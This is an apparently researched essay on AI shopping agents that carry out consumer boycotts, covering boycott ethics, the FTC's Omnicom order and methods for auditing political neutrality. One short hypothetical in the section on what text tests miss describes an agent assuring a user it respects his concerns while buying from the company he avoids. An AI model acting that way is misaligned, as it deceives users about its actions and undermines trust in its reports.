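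In the third week, Bud Light lost 8.3 points of its share of the domestic premium beer market, and two rivals gained nearly all of it (4.1 points for Coors Light and 3.7 for Miller Lite), according to MASB, a marketing standards body. MASB's *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4* argues that "boycott" is the wrong word, because the customers made no demands that the company could meet. They came to prefer another beer, and a year later they hadn't come back. Mittal (2023), a business professor, goes further and blames a mediocre product and bad management, and sees the Mulvaney post as only the trigger. That could explain why Bud Light's customers were ready to leave, but not why the losses were larger in Republican counties.

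Target and Tesla also lost sales in 2025 while campaigners were boycotting them. Target blamed the reaction to its diversity announcement, but also tariffs and weak consumer confidence, so its total sales don't show how much the boycott contributed. Tesla faced stronger competition and was selling ageing models. To separate these causes from politics, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues at Yale compared car registrations over time in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. They concluded that Elon Musk's political activity had lost Tesla many American sales between late 2022 and spring 2025, and had increased other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars. Their estimate covers everyone whom Musk's politics put off buying a Tesla, including people who wouldn't have called their decision a boycott.

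### What an agent would change

An agent would remove two of the limits on these boycotts, forgetting and effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a company's customers start a boycott and half of those still taking part give up every four weeks. Over a year, the company loses just over 1% of its sales. If agents do all the boycotters' buying and apply the boycott all year, the company loses 10%, eight or nine times as much, from the same number of people who were equally angry on the first day.

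Shopping agents would leave other limits on boycotts in place. Beer drinkers could easily switch from Bud Light to Coors Light, but an agent can't create an equally good substitute where none exists. It also can't make Goya's core customers want to boycott Goya. And as long as agents handle so few purchases, a boycott that exists only in their settings can't have as large an effect as the Bud Light boycott did.

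Counter-buying could increase or decrease. Trump's supporters bought Goya because they had heard about the boycott, but a boycott made up of a million private settings attracts no publicity. Alder might lose customers for months before any of its supporters find out. A tool that only excludes companies also doesn't help people who want to support one. It helped Nora leave Target, but it doesn't help Paul if he wants to reward Target for dropping its hiring goals. Buycott let users support Koch Industries as well as avoid it, and a developer that wants to treat both sides equally could offer the same choice.

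### Boycotts as private lawmaking

A boycott that lasts for years puts more pressure on a company than one that fades, so it needs a better justification. The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that many consumer campaigns are a kind of vigilantism. As Matsuo (2023) explains, Hussain distinguished people who shop for price and quality from people who shop to change society. He worried about the second group because they use private purchases to drive whatever they consider wrong out of society.

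His argument starts from how a democracy settles disputes. Citizens who disagree about, say, how employers should treat their staff have an equal vote, and their representatives have to debate the question in public. A consumer campaign can force the same change on a company without either safeguard. People with more money have more influence, and the workers who may lose their jobs have no say. Hussain didn't conclude that such campaigns are always wrong. He thought they were acceptable as an early stage of lawmaking, on roughly these conditions:

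- The campaign deprives nobody of basic liberties.
- It pursues a reasonable idea of the common good.
- The legislature hasn't already settled the matter.
- Its members reach their position through open and representative discussion.
- It aims to put the issue before the legislature.

Nora's boycott of Alder probably meets the first two conditions. The third is harder because federal law has barred employers from firing people for being gay or transgender since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, but doesn't require companies to run diversity programmes. Using an agent makes the last two harder to meet. The boycotters in the *Claiborne* case held a meeting, agreed on demands and had leaders who could negotiate. A million people with the same setting have never discussed anything with each other, so Alder's managers would have nobody to offer a compromise to.

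Several philosophers think Hussain asks too much. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, argue that his distinction between the two kinds of shopper is incoherent and has counterintuitive consequences. The shoe example supports them. If a million agents switch from Alder to Cedar because Cedar is a dollar cheaper, Alder's workers suffer as much as they would in a boycott, and nobody consults them in either case.

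MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism. They place it among the many ways people try to change the world, alongside political activism, volunteering and donations. Those activities don't need a legislature's approval, and wealthy people have more influence through donations too. Matsuo takes a middle position, defending a restrained vigilantism that gives ethical consumption a larger role than Hussain did.

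Anyone who defends consumer pressure has to accept it from people they disagree with. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the case of shoppers who press companies to treat animals better. If that is permissible, it is hard to see why other shoppers may not press pharmacies about what they stock. Nora can't claim a right to punish Alder and deny Paul the right to punish Birch just because she is sure he is mistaken.

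Hussain's conditions seem too strict for one shopper, since Nora doesn't owe anyone a representative discussion before she buys shoes. They make more sense for whoever combines the purchases of a million shoppers, because that person or company has the power that worried him. They are hardest to satisfy when the boycott is a default. A user who never opened the settings isn't trying to change society, so only the developer is, and it is using 95 million people's purchases to do it.

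Other philosophers start from the purpose of a boycott. Linda Radzik treats some boycotts as social punishment, which would include Nora's if she wants to punish Alder for having discriminated. Punishment normally requires proof of a wrong, a penalty in proportion to it, and an end. An agent can establish the wrong only as well as its data allow, and it doesn't assess whether the penalty is proportionate or when it should end. Alder can lose sales for a fourth year over one bad policy because nobody changed the setting, without anyone having decided that this is a fair penalty.

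Yael Peled sees boycotting as a collective refusal to treat an injustice as normal. By that standard, an automatic boycott can fail for the opposite reason, because nobody notices the refusal. Nora may have forgotten that she is refusing anything, and Alder sees only that its sales are down.

A developer can deal with part of this by asking Nora what would end her boycott. An answer such as "until Alder adopts written protections" gives the company a way to end the boycott and the agent a condition to check. A criterion based on current data already works this way, since Alder leaves the list when its score improves. But a company that a user excluded by name stays on the list until someone removes it. People who gave up Target for Lent meant to avoid it for about six weeks, and an agent that stored only "avoid Target" would still keep them away the following Christmas.

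The agent could therefore ask users once a year whether they still want to avoid the companies they named. Many won't answer, so the developer needs a rule for those who don't. If the boycott lapses, Nora's money goes to a company she once rejected. If it continues, Alder loses sales because of a decision Nora may no longer agree with. It seems better to continue the boycott and remind her at the next purchase it affects, because letting it lapse would reverse an instruction she actually gave.

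### Is the developer a directory or an organiser?

Developers who want no responsibility for the combined effect can compare their agent to a telephone directory or a web browser. People can use a directory to call a shop with a complaint and a browser to buy from its rival, but nobody blames the directory's publisher or the browser's maker when the shop closes, because users decide what to do with the information. If makers of general-purpose tools had to answer for the combined effect of everything their customers did with them, they would have to supervise every customer.

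But unlike a directory's publisher, a developer can count how many profiles exclude Alder. Nora can't tell whether she is one of ten people boycotting it or one of a million. The developer can also change every profile overnight. People usually have more responsibility for harm that they can foresee and easily prevent, and here only the developer can do both.

A developer could avoid learning the combined effect of boycotts by keeping boycott profiles on users' phones. Protecting privacy is a good reason to store the profiles there, but it is a weak excuse for not knowing the effect, since software can count exclusions without recording who made them.

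A false entry can test the two views. Higher scores in the first index mean weaker protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index lists Fir at 70 instead of 10 because someone confused it with another company. Every agent that excludes companies scoring 40 or more stops buying from Fir, which would otherwise have sold 500 pairs a day through those agents at $89 each. After two days, Fir discovers the error and sends the developer its written policy.

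If the developer corrects the entry at once, Fir has lost 1,000 sales, or $89,000. If the developer waits 300 days for the index's next edition, Fir will have lost 150,000 sales, or about $13.4 million. Nora and the other users aren't responsible for either loss, because they asked to avoid companies with weak protections and Fir isn't one.

The comparison with a directory works fairly well for the first two days. The index's publisher made the mistake, and the developer passed it on without knowing, though the developer is partly at fault if it never checked the index's accuracy. The comparison fails once the developer has read Fir's letter. More than 99% of the larger loss comes after that point, when the developer knows about the error and could remove it in minutes. The developer can't blame the users for that loss, because it is no longer doing what they asked.

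The answer is different if the entry is true. If Alder does have weak protections and a million people want to avoid it for that reason, its losses may be enormous even though no one has made a mistake. A developer that quietly sent some of those people back to Alder would be overriding their choices to protect a company, and it would have to decide how much damage is too much. Paul's side would then ask why the developer hadn't protected Birch in the same way.

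So a developer that knows the combined effect has a duty to make sure it comes from what users want and what companies have done, not from the developer's own errors or defaults. Knowing the effect doesn't oblige the developer to limit it. Critics of the directory comparison might want a broader duty, but a developer can carry out this one without judging whose boycott deserves to succeed.

### The Omnicom order

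American regulators have dealt with a similar problem in advertising. Agencies buy space for many clients and often keep lists of websites to avoid, so that clients' advertisements don't appear beside offensive material. In December 2024 Omnicom agreed to buy a rival agency group, Interpublic, for $13.5 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleged that agencies had coordinated on which sites to avoid, and that the merger would make such coordination more likely. It allowed the deal on conditions, which it finalized in September 2025.

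The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Omnicom to rely on exclusion lists, ratings or rankings based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints, their commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, or whether they meet journalistic standards set by an outside body. The ban applies to the United States and lasts ten years. Omnicom didn't admit breaking the law.

Clients' own choices are an exception. Omnicom may use a political exclusion list that it develops at a particular client's "express and individualized direction" (FTC, 2025), but it may not offer that list to anyone else. Daniel Guarnera, who directs the FTC's competition bureau, said the action preserved individual advertisers' ability to choose where their advertisements go.

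The order binds only Omnicom, and Nora is a consumer choosing shoes, not a company buying advertising space. But if a regulator wrote similar rules for a shopping agent, its features would probably fare like this:

| Feature | Likely treatment under similar rules |
|---|---|
| Nora names Alder herself | Allowed, because she directed it |
| Nora approves a criterion and the agent compiles a list for her | Probably allowed, though the developer chose the data |
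| Nora ticks a box that applies the same ready-made list to everyone | Doubtful, because nobody developed the list at her direction |
| The agent suggests Nora's list to other users | Forbidden |
| The agent excludes Alder by default | Forbidden |

The exception resembles the developer's claim to neutrality, since in both cases an intermediary escapes blame by following each client's instructions. But the FTC accepts the exception only when those instructions are specific. Under a strict reading of that requirement, a developer could still let Nora choose the Corporate Equality Index, but couldn't assume that by choosing it she had directed every judgement it contains.

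The FTC also made Omnicom track the combined effect. Omnicom must file five annual reports that include how many times each publisher appears on clients' political exclusion lists, even though those lists are legal. It must also employ a monitor, approved by FTC staff, to hear outsiders' complaints about its compliance. The developer of a shopping agent could publish similar counts and give companies like Fir someone to complain to, without waiting for a regulator to require it.

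### Later cases

In April 2026 the FTC and eight Republican-led states sued three more agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's American media business, and settled with them at once. The complaint alleged that from 2018 the agencies had agreed on a common "brand safety floor", a minimum standard that every website had to meet. According to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*, the standard drew on claims of misinformation by outside groups such as NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog. The FTC argued that the agencies should have competed to offer clients better standards, and that agreeing on one had removed that competition.

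The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott over political content*, so no court has tested that theory against the facts of their case. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) reports that Havas settled in June on undisclosed terms, the last of the six largest agency groups to do so.

The alleged agreement between rivals matters most for shopping agents. Two developers that independently license the same index haven't obviously agreed on anything. If they met and agreed on a common threshold, or a list of companies that no agent should buy from, they would be much closer to the conduct in the complaint. A developer that wants to avoid this should choose its sources independently and record its reasons.

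The FTC also pursued the groups whose ratings the agencies had used. In May 2025 it demanded documents from NewsGuard about its methods, its communications and the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism and that the Omnicom order effectively stopped a major customer from using its ratings. The FTC withdrew the demand in April, saying the new settlements had made it unnecessary. A judge then refused to suspend the FTC's restrictions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October an appeals court questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard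 Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

Media Matters did better. In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's investigation of it, finding that the investigation probably violated the First Amendment, and an appeals court voted two to one to keep the block, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. In May 2026 the FTC settled, withdrew its demand and promised not to issue a comparable one, according to Mondaq.

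### The free-speech objections

Critics of these orders argue that choosing where to advertise is expression, for agencies as well as their clients. Elise Phillips of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, said that the Omnicom order "polices lawful expressive conduct", according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which represents NewsGuard, similarly argues that ratings are journalism protected by the First Amendment (FIRE, 2026). If that is right, a campaign group that scores companies on diversity has the same protection, whichever side it is on.

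The FTC denies that it retaliated against anyone, and its best defence is that free speech doesn't include a right for competitors to fix a common standard. That justifies a ban on collusion better than it justifies a rule that stops one agency, acting alone, from recommending a list it believes in. Critics also doubt the FTC's motives. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that the trial judge in the Media Matters case found that "retaliatory animus" had caused the FTC's demand, though that finding was preliminary. The text of the Omnicom order treats left-wing and right-wing publishers alike, but the order's aim could still be partisan.

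There is also a practical objection to treating a list as a user's choice only if she compiled it herself. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* points out that advertisers now have to do more of the research for their own lists. A large company can pay someone to do it, but Nora can't investigate every shoemaker. If only her own lists counted, a boycott setting would be useful mainly to people with a lot of spare time. She needs to rely on other people's research, so somebody other than Nora has to answer for its mistakes.

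## Auditing a boycott feature for political neutrality

A single user can't tell whether a boycott setting works as well for other people. Nora can check her own shoes, but somebody has to open an account for each of them and compare the results to learn whether Paul gets worse service. AI developers already run similar tests on the text their models write. These are a good starting point for an audit, but they don't measure purchases.

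### How developers test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with slants from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

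Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired requests, which is closer to what an audit of Nora and Paul needs. It tested six models on 1,350 pairs, each made up of two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough and helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 97%, Anthropic's two models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic had a conflict of interest in grading its rivals with its own model, but a rival came first, and GPT-5's grades matched Claude's 92% of the time.

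In 2026 researchers outside these companies tried other methods. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans. Participants gave their own position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated AI answers without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among people on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned the same way, but less. Grok's averages were almost equal, though it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. The most balanced answers gave each side one short paragraph and scored 0.69 and 0.68.

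Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, asked experts instead of the public. (The team includes Andrew Hall, who proposed letting chatbot users pick a viewpoint, and Jillian Fisher, who led the work on the eight approximations.) The experts agreed on rules for different kinds of request. Under one rule, a model is neutral if it argues a position at the user's request, but not if it refuses to. An automated grader reproduced the experts' verdicts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

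Forum AI, which published the paper, builds evaluations like this one, so it stands to gain from the paper's conclusion that AI companies need outside evaluators. In May, Forum AI reported that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer failed if it had one fault of any kind, so readers can learn little about bias alone from that figure.

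### What tests of text miss

OpenAI left web search out of its test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. A boycott setting depends more on those systems than on the model's prose. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT's personalisation settings "don't change the facts", only how the model communicates them, whereas a boycott setting changes which products the user sees.

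A model should also behave differently when making a purchase than when writing an essay. OpenAI counts amplifying the user's stance as a fault, and Anthropic measures how often a model mentions the other side's arguments. But Paul doesn't want a shopping agent to defend Birch's hiring policy whenever he buys socks. Goldfarb and colleagues' rule about requested positions fits shopping better, because the agent's job is to carry out a one-sided instruction.

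A grader who reads only the reply can also miss that the agent didn't follow the user's instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, when used as a grader, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A shopping agent could likewise tell Paul that it respects his concerns and then buy from Birch.

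Developers seem to treat political bias and agents' actions as separate subjects. The contents page of a 2026 Anthropic system card, which reports tests of a new model, lists political even-handedness under safeguards, while the chapter on agents covers misuse and attacks. Two other kinds of test examine a model's choices. Danish researchers asked chatbots which party users should vote for and found that the chatbots tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) presents a method for testing whether AI assistants have stable brand preferences. An audit of a boycott setting has to combine these tests by giving the agent political instructions and checking what it buys.

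### Five steps for an outside auditor

The auditor first creates mirrored users with opposing criteria but the same budget, address and shopping list. The criteria must be equally specific. "Avoid companies with no written protections for transgender staff" pairs well with "avoid companies that count being a woman in an applicant's favour", because each names one practice and one group. If the second instruction were "avoid woke companies", that user's results would look worse merely because the instruction was vaguer. The auditor can use the repeated-prompt test for deliberately vague instructions.

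The pairs should follow the sides of each issue, not the parties. Stray and colleagues found that people's views on labour unions had little to do with the liberal-conservative divide, so a user who avoids unionised companies is a poor stand-in for a Republican. They also took their prompts from real Reddit posts and found that models got lower ratings when the prompt was angry or loaded. An auditor should likewise collect wording from real people, with as many angry instructions from one side as from the other, and test the app that customers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping relies on queries written by researchers and on developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the customer app.

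The auditor next compares how the agent serves the mirrored users, counting refusals and clarifying questions and timing the setup of each profile. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. Researchers from both sides can make one before the test by checking a sample of companies' records and dropping any company they can't agree on. The auditor should report two numbers, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If only 10 of 100 companies meet a criterion, an agent that excludes no companies still classifies 90 correctly.

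Price needs splitting as well:

price paid − cheapest offer = (cheapest acceptable offer − cheapest offer) + (price paid − cheapest acceptable offer).

Suppose the cheapest shoes cost $80, the cheapest from a company that Nora accepts cost $86, and the agent pays $89. The boycott accounts for $6 of the extra $9, which depends on what companies charge, and the agent wasted the other $3.

The auditor then swaps the data source, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many purchases change. It tests the default the same way, using test users who set no criteria. Agents vary from run to run, so the auditor has to repeat some purchases without swapping anything. It should also control for the order of the offers, as Buecheler and colleagues advise. An outsider can swap the source only if the product lets users pick one or the developer provides a test copy.

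The auditor measures how much the exclusion lists of users on the same side overlap, using the measure applied earlier to the four lists of shoemakers. Some overlap is natural among people who agree. The auditor can estimate how much by asking real people to make their own lists from the same company records, without an agent.

Last, the auditor reports the errors and records how long the developer takes to correct them. It should also ask some of the affected companies to complain, since they may get a faster or slower answer than a customer does, and check that corrections reach existing profiles. Planting a false entry would be a more controlled test, but the auditor should do this only in a test copy, because a company would lose sales if the entry were in the real product.

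The results below are invented. They represent an audit that tested 25 pairs of criteria with 20 purchases for each criterion, or 500 per side, and took the number of users from the developer. The sales figures assume that each user makes one $50 purchase a month and that the boycott redirects 12% of those purchases.

| Measure | Nora's side | Paul's side |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria refused | 2% | 2% |
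| Criteria that led to a clarifying question | 31% | 33% |
| Companies meeting the criterion that the agent excluded | 90% | 89% |
| Other companies that it excluded by mistake | 4% | 4% |
| Cost of the boycott itself, per purchase | $5.10 | $2.30 |
| Money wasted by the agent, per purchase | $0.60 | $0.70 |
| Time to set up a profile | 45 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Purchases that changed with nothing swapped | 6% | 6% |
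| Purchases that changed with a different data source | 24% | 24% |
| Purchases that changed with a different default | 16% | 16% |
| Overlap between agents' exclusion lists | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Overlap between lists people made themselves | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Typical time to correct an error | 4 days | 4 days |
| Users with criteria like these | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Monthly sales moved away from excluded companies | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

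Twenty purchases under one criterion tend to succeed or fail together, so the auditor should treat the 25 pairs as its sample, not the 500 purchases. If the accuracy gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin on the average gap is about

2 × 10 / √25 = 4 points.

The agent caught 90% of the companies it should have excluded for Nora's side and 89% for Paul's, and the true gap probably lies between 5 points in Nora's favour and 3 in Paul's. If the auditor decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to 6 points, the product passes on this measure. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because with only four pairs the margin would exceed 10 points and a lopsided product could easily pass. The auditor should also publish the result for each pair, because an agent could favour different sides on different issues and still be balanced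 on average, as Grok was.

In the swaps, the developer's choice of data source changes about 18% of purchases by people with criteria, and its choice of default changes about 10% of purchases by people without, after subtracting the 6% that change anyway. If 95% of users set no criteria, as in the earlier example, and everyone buys equally often, the default affects about 9.5% of all purchases and the data source about 0.9%. In that case, an audit that tested only people with criteria would miss most of the developer's influence.

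### A pass on treatment and a failure on effect

As far as the audit can show, this product treats the two sides equally. It is not neutral in effect, because the companies that Nora's side avoids lose three times as much in sales. The auditor can conclude that, for these criteria and this version, users on both sides got equally good tools, and that the difference in lost sales matches the difference in the number of users. These findings don't establish that the developer wanted this result, or that the product provides equal service for causes the auditor didn't test.

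Auditors should also examine why one side has three times as many users. If the developer advertised mainly to people like Nora, or listed her causes first, it produced part of the gap. Suppose the developer shows a random half of new users a balanced menu, and the ratio in that half falls from 3:1 to 2:1. Then the old menu caused some of the gap, and the product no longer clearly passes the test of treating both sides equally. If the ratio doesn't change, the gap more likely reflects who wants to boycott.

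If Nora's boycott costs more only because the companies she avoids are cheaper, that isn't unequal treatment. But the developer might be treating her unequally if its partner shops mostly sell brands on her side's boycott lists.

An audit soon goes out of date because developers change their models and data. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to reuse about 65% of their test prompts in each round, so that results stay comparable, and replace the rest. They keep the prompts secret so that developers can't train for the test. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets others check its work. An auditor of a boycott setting could get most of both benefits by publishing its method and old criteria while keeping the current criteria secret.

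### Why the two sides' lists needn't be equally long

An audit that required both sides' boycotts to exclude the same number of companies could force the agent to make false accusations. Suppose that of 1,000 companies, 200 have no written protections for transgender staff and 50 favour women in hiring. To make Paul's list as long as Nora's, the agent would have to falsely list 150 companies as favouring women. If a user sincerely wants to avoid shoemakers that hide government tracking chips in their soles, and none do, the right list is empty.

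Goldfarb and colleagues consider a model to have failed at neutrality if it presents well-supported and poorly supported claims as equals. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that data quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that insists on balance may have to use misinformation. Stray and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. A boycott setting can't avoid it, because every exclusion depends on a factual claim about a company.

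But a developer could use this as an excuse. Paul's list may be short because few companies do what he objects to, or because nobody has looked. The auditor can find out which by researching a random sample of companies by hand. If 5% of them favour women in hiring and the agent finds nearly all of those, his list is short because the practice is rare. If 20% do and the agent misses most of them, his list is short because the data are poor.

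Equal error rates are a better target than equal lists, but even they don't make the lists equally reliable. Suppose the agent catches 90% of the companies that meet each criterion and wrongly excludes 4% of the rest:

| | Nora's criterion | Paul's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly excluded | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrongly excluded | 32 of 800 | 38 of 950 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 15% | 46% |

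Almost half the companies on Paul's list don't belong there, because the conduct he objects to is rarer and so mistakes make up a larger share of the list. The developer could require stronger evidence for Paul's criterion, but the agent would then miss more companies that do belong. The auditor should report the share of each list that is wrong and show readers the trade-off.

### Taking choices away from the developer

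An audit measures the effects of the developer's residual choices. Other measures would move some of those choices to somebody else.

Outside list-keepers could decide which companies meet a criterion and where the threshold lies. Users would subscribe to a list, and the developer would only apply it. This moves those choices to the list-keeper, but the developer keeps some influence if it decides which lists to offer. A panel with members from both sides could keep the factual records, such as which companies have a written policy. It would be less suitable for deciding what counts as discrimination, because a majority of the panel would then be settling the argument between Nora and Paul.

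Expert list-keepers may also judge evidence better than a model working alone. Goldfarb and colleagues compared their grader with ones that AI coding agents had designed without expert help. On a scale where 0 is chance, their grader's agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the coding agents never saw the experts' definition of "bad". Still, a developer that lets a model pick its own evidence shouldn't assume the model will recognise a poor source.

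A portable profile is a boycott profile that a user can take from one agent to another. Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* includes portable preferences among its early principles for shopping agents. With portability, a developer can no longer keep users who dislike its other choices just because they don't want to start again. But whoever designs the file format gains power, because a format with a field for "political donations" and none for "hiring preferences" limits the criteria users can carry over, as a menu would. The profile would also have to record the approved wording, the source and the threshold, or Nora's new agent could apply a different meaning of "discriminate". An auditor could load one profile into several agents and compare their lists. However, a file of somebody's political objections is easy to copy and misuse.

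Developers who publish their defaults and sources still have to choose them, though publishing makes a bad choice harder to keep. It also gives influence to people who read the disclosures and complain, which organised campaigns do more than ordinary shoppers.

The political nutrition label that Fisher and colleagues suggest would show users a description of a system's slant, so the developer would no longer decide whether to mention it. For a boycott setting, the label could show Paul that the main index for his cause covers far fewer companies than the main index for Nora's. Whoever designs the label, though, chooses what counts as a slant. A single left-to-right score would be a poor design because views on some issues follow that line only weakly. Separate figures for each cause would be more useful, and the audit already produces them.

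Standards for loyal agents would bar developers from putting their own income first. Consumer Reports, which tests products for American consumers, is working on such standards with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Its article *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a shopper who asks for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent recommends the one that serves him best, while a disloyal agent might recommend the one whose manufacturer pays the highest commission. The article says a developer could be a fiduciary, which must put the user's interests first, a contractor, which has the duties in its contract, or a technology provider, which supplies a tool and leaves the risk with the user, much like the publisher of a telephone directory.

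A duty of loyalty would prevent Fir from paying to become Nora's substitute for Alder, but the duty applies to each user separately. An agent could serve both Nora and Paul as well as its data allow and still serve Paul much worse because it has worse data about his cause. A loyalty test would therefore have to include mirrored users to provide any evidence about political neutrality.

The standards are also at an early stage. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* promises a set of tests, but says development will focus on tasks that go as intended and leave problems for later. Boycotts often run into problems, such as when every seller is on the exclusion list. Consumer Reports would also be making choices of its own. It would help write the standard, might run the tests, and supplies the product ratings that its own planned agent will use, so somebody else should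 audit that agent.
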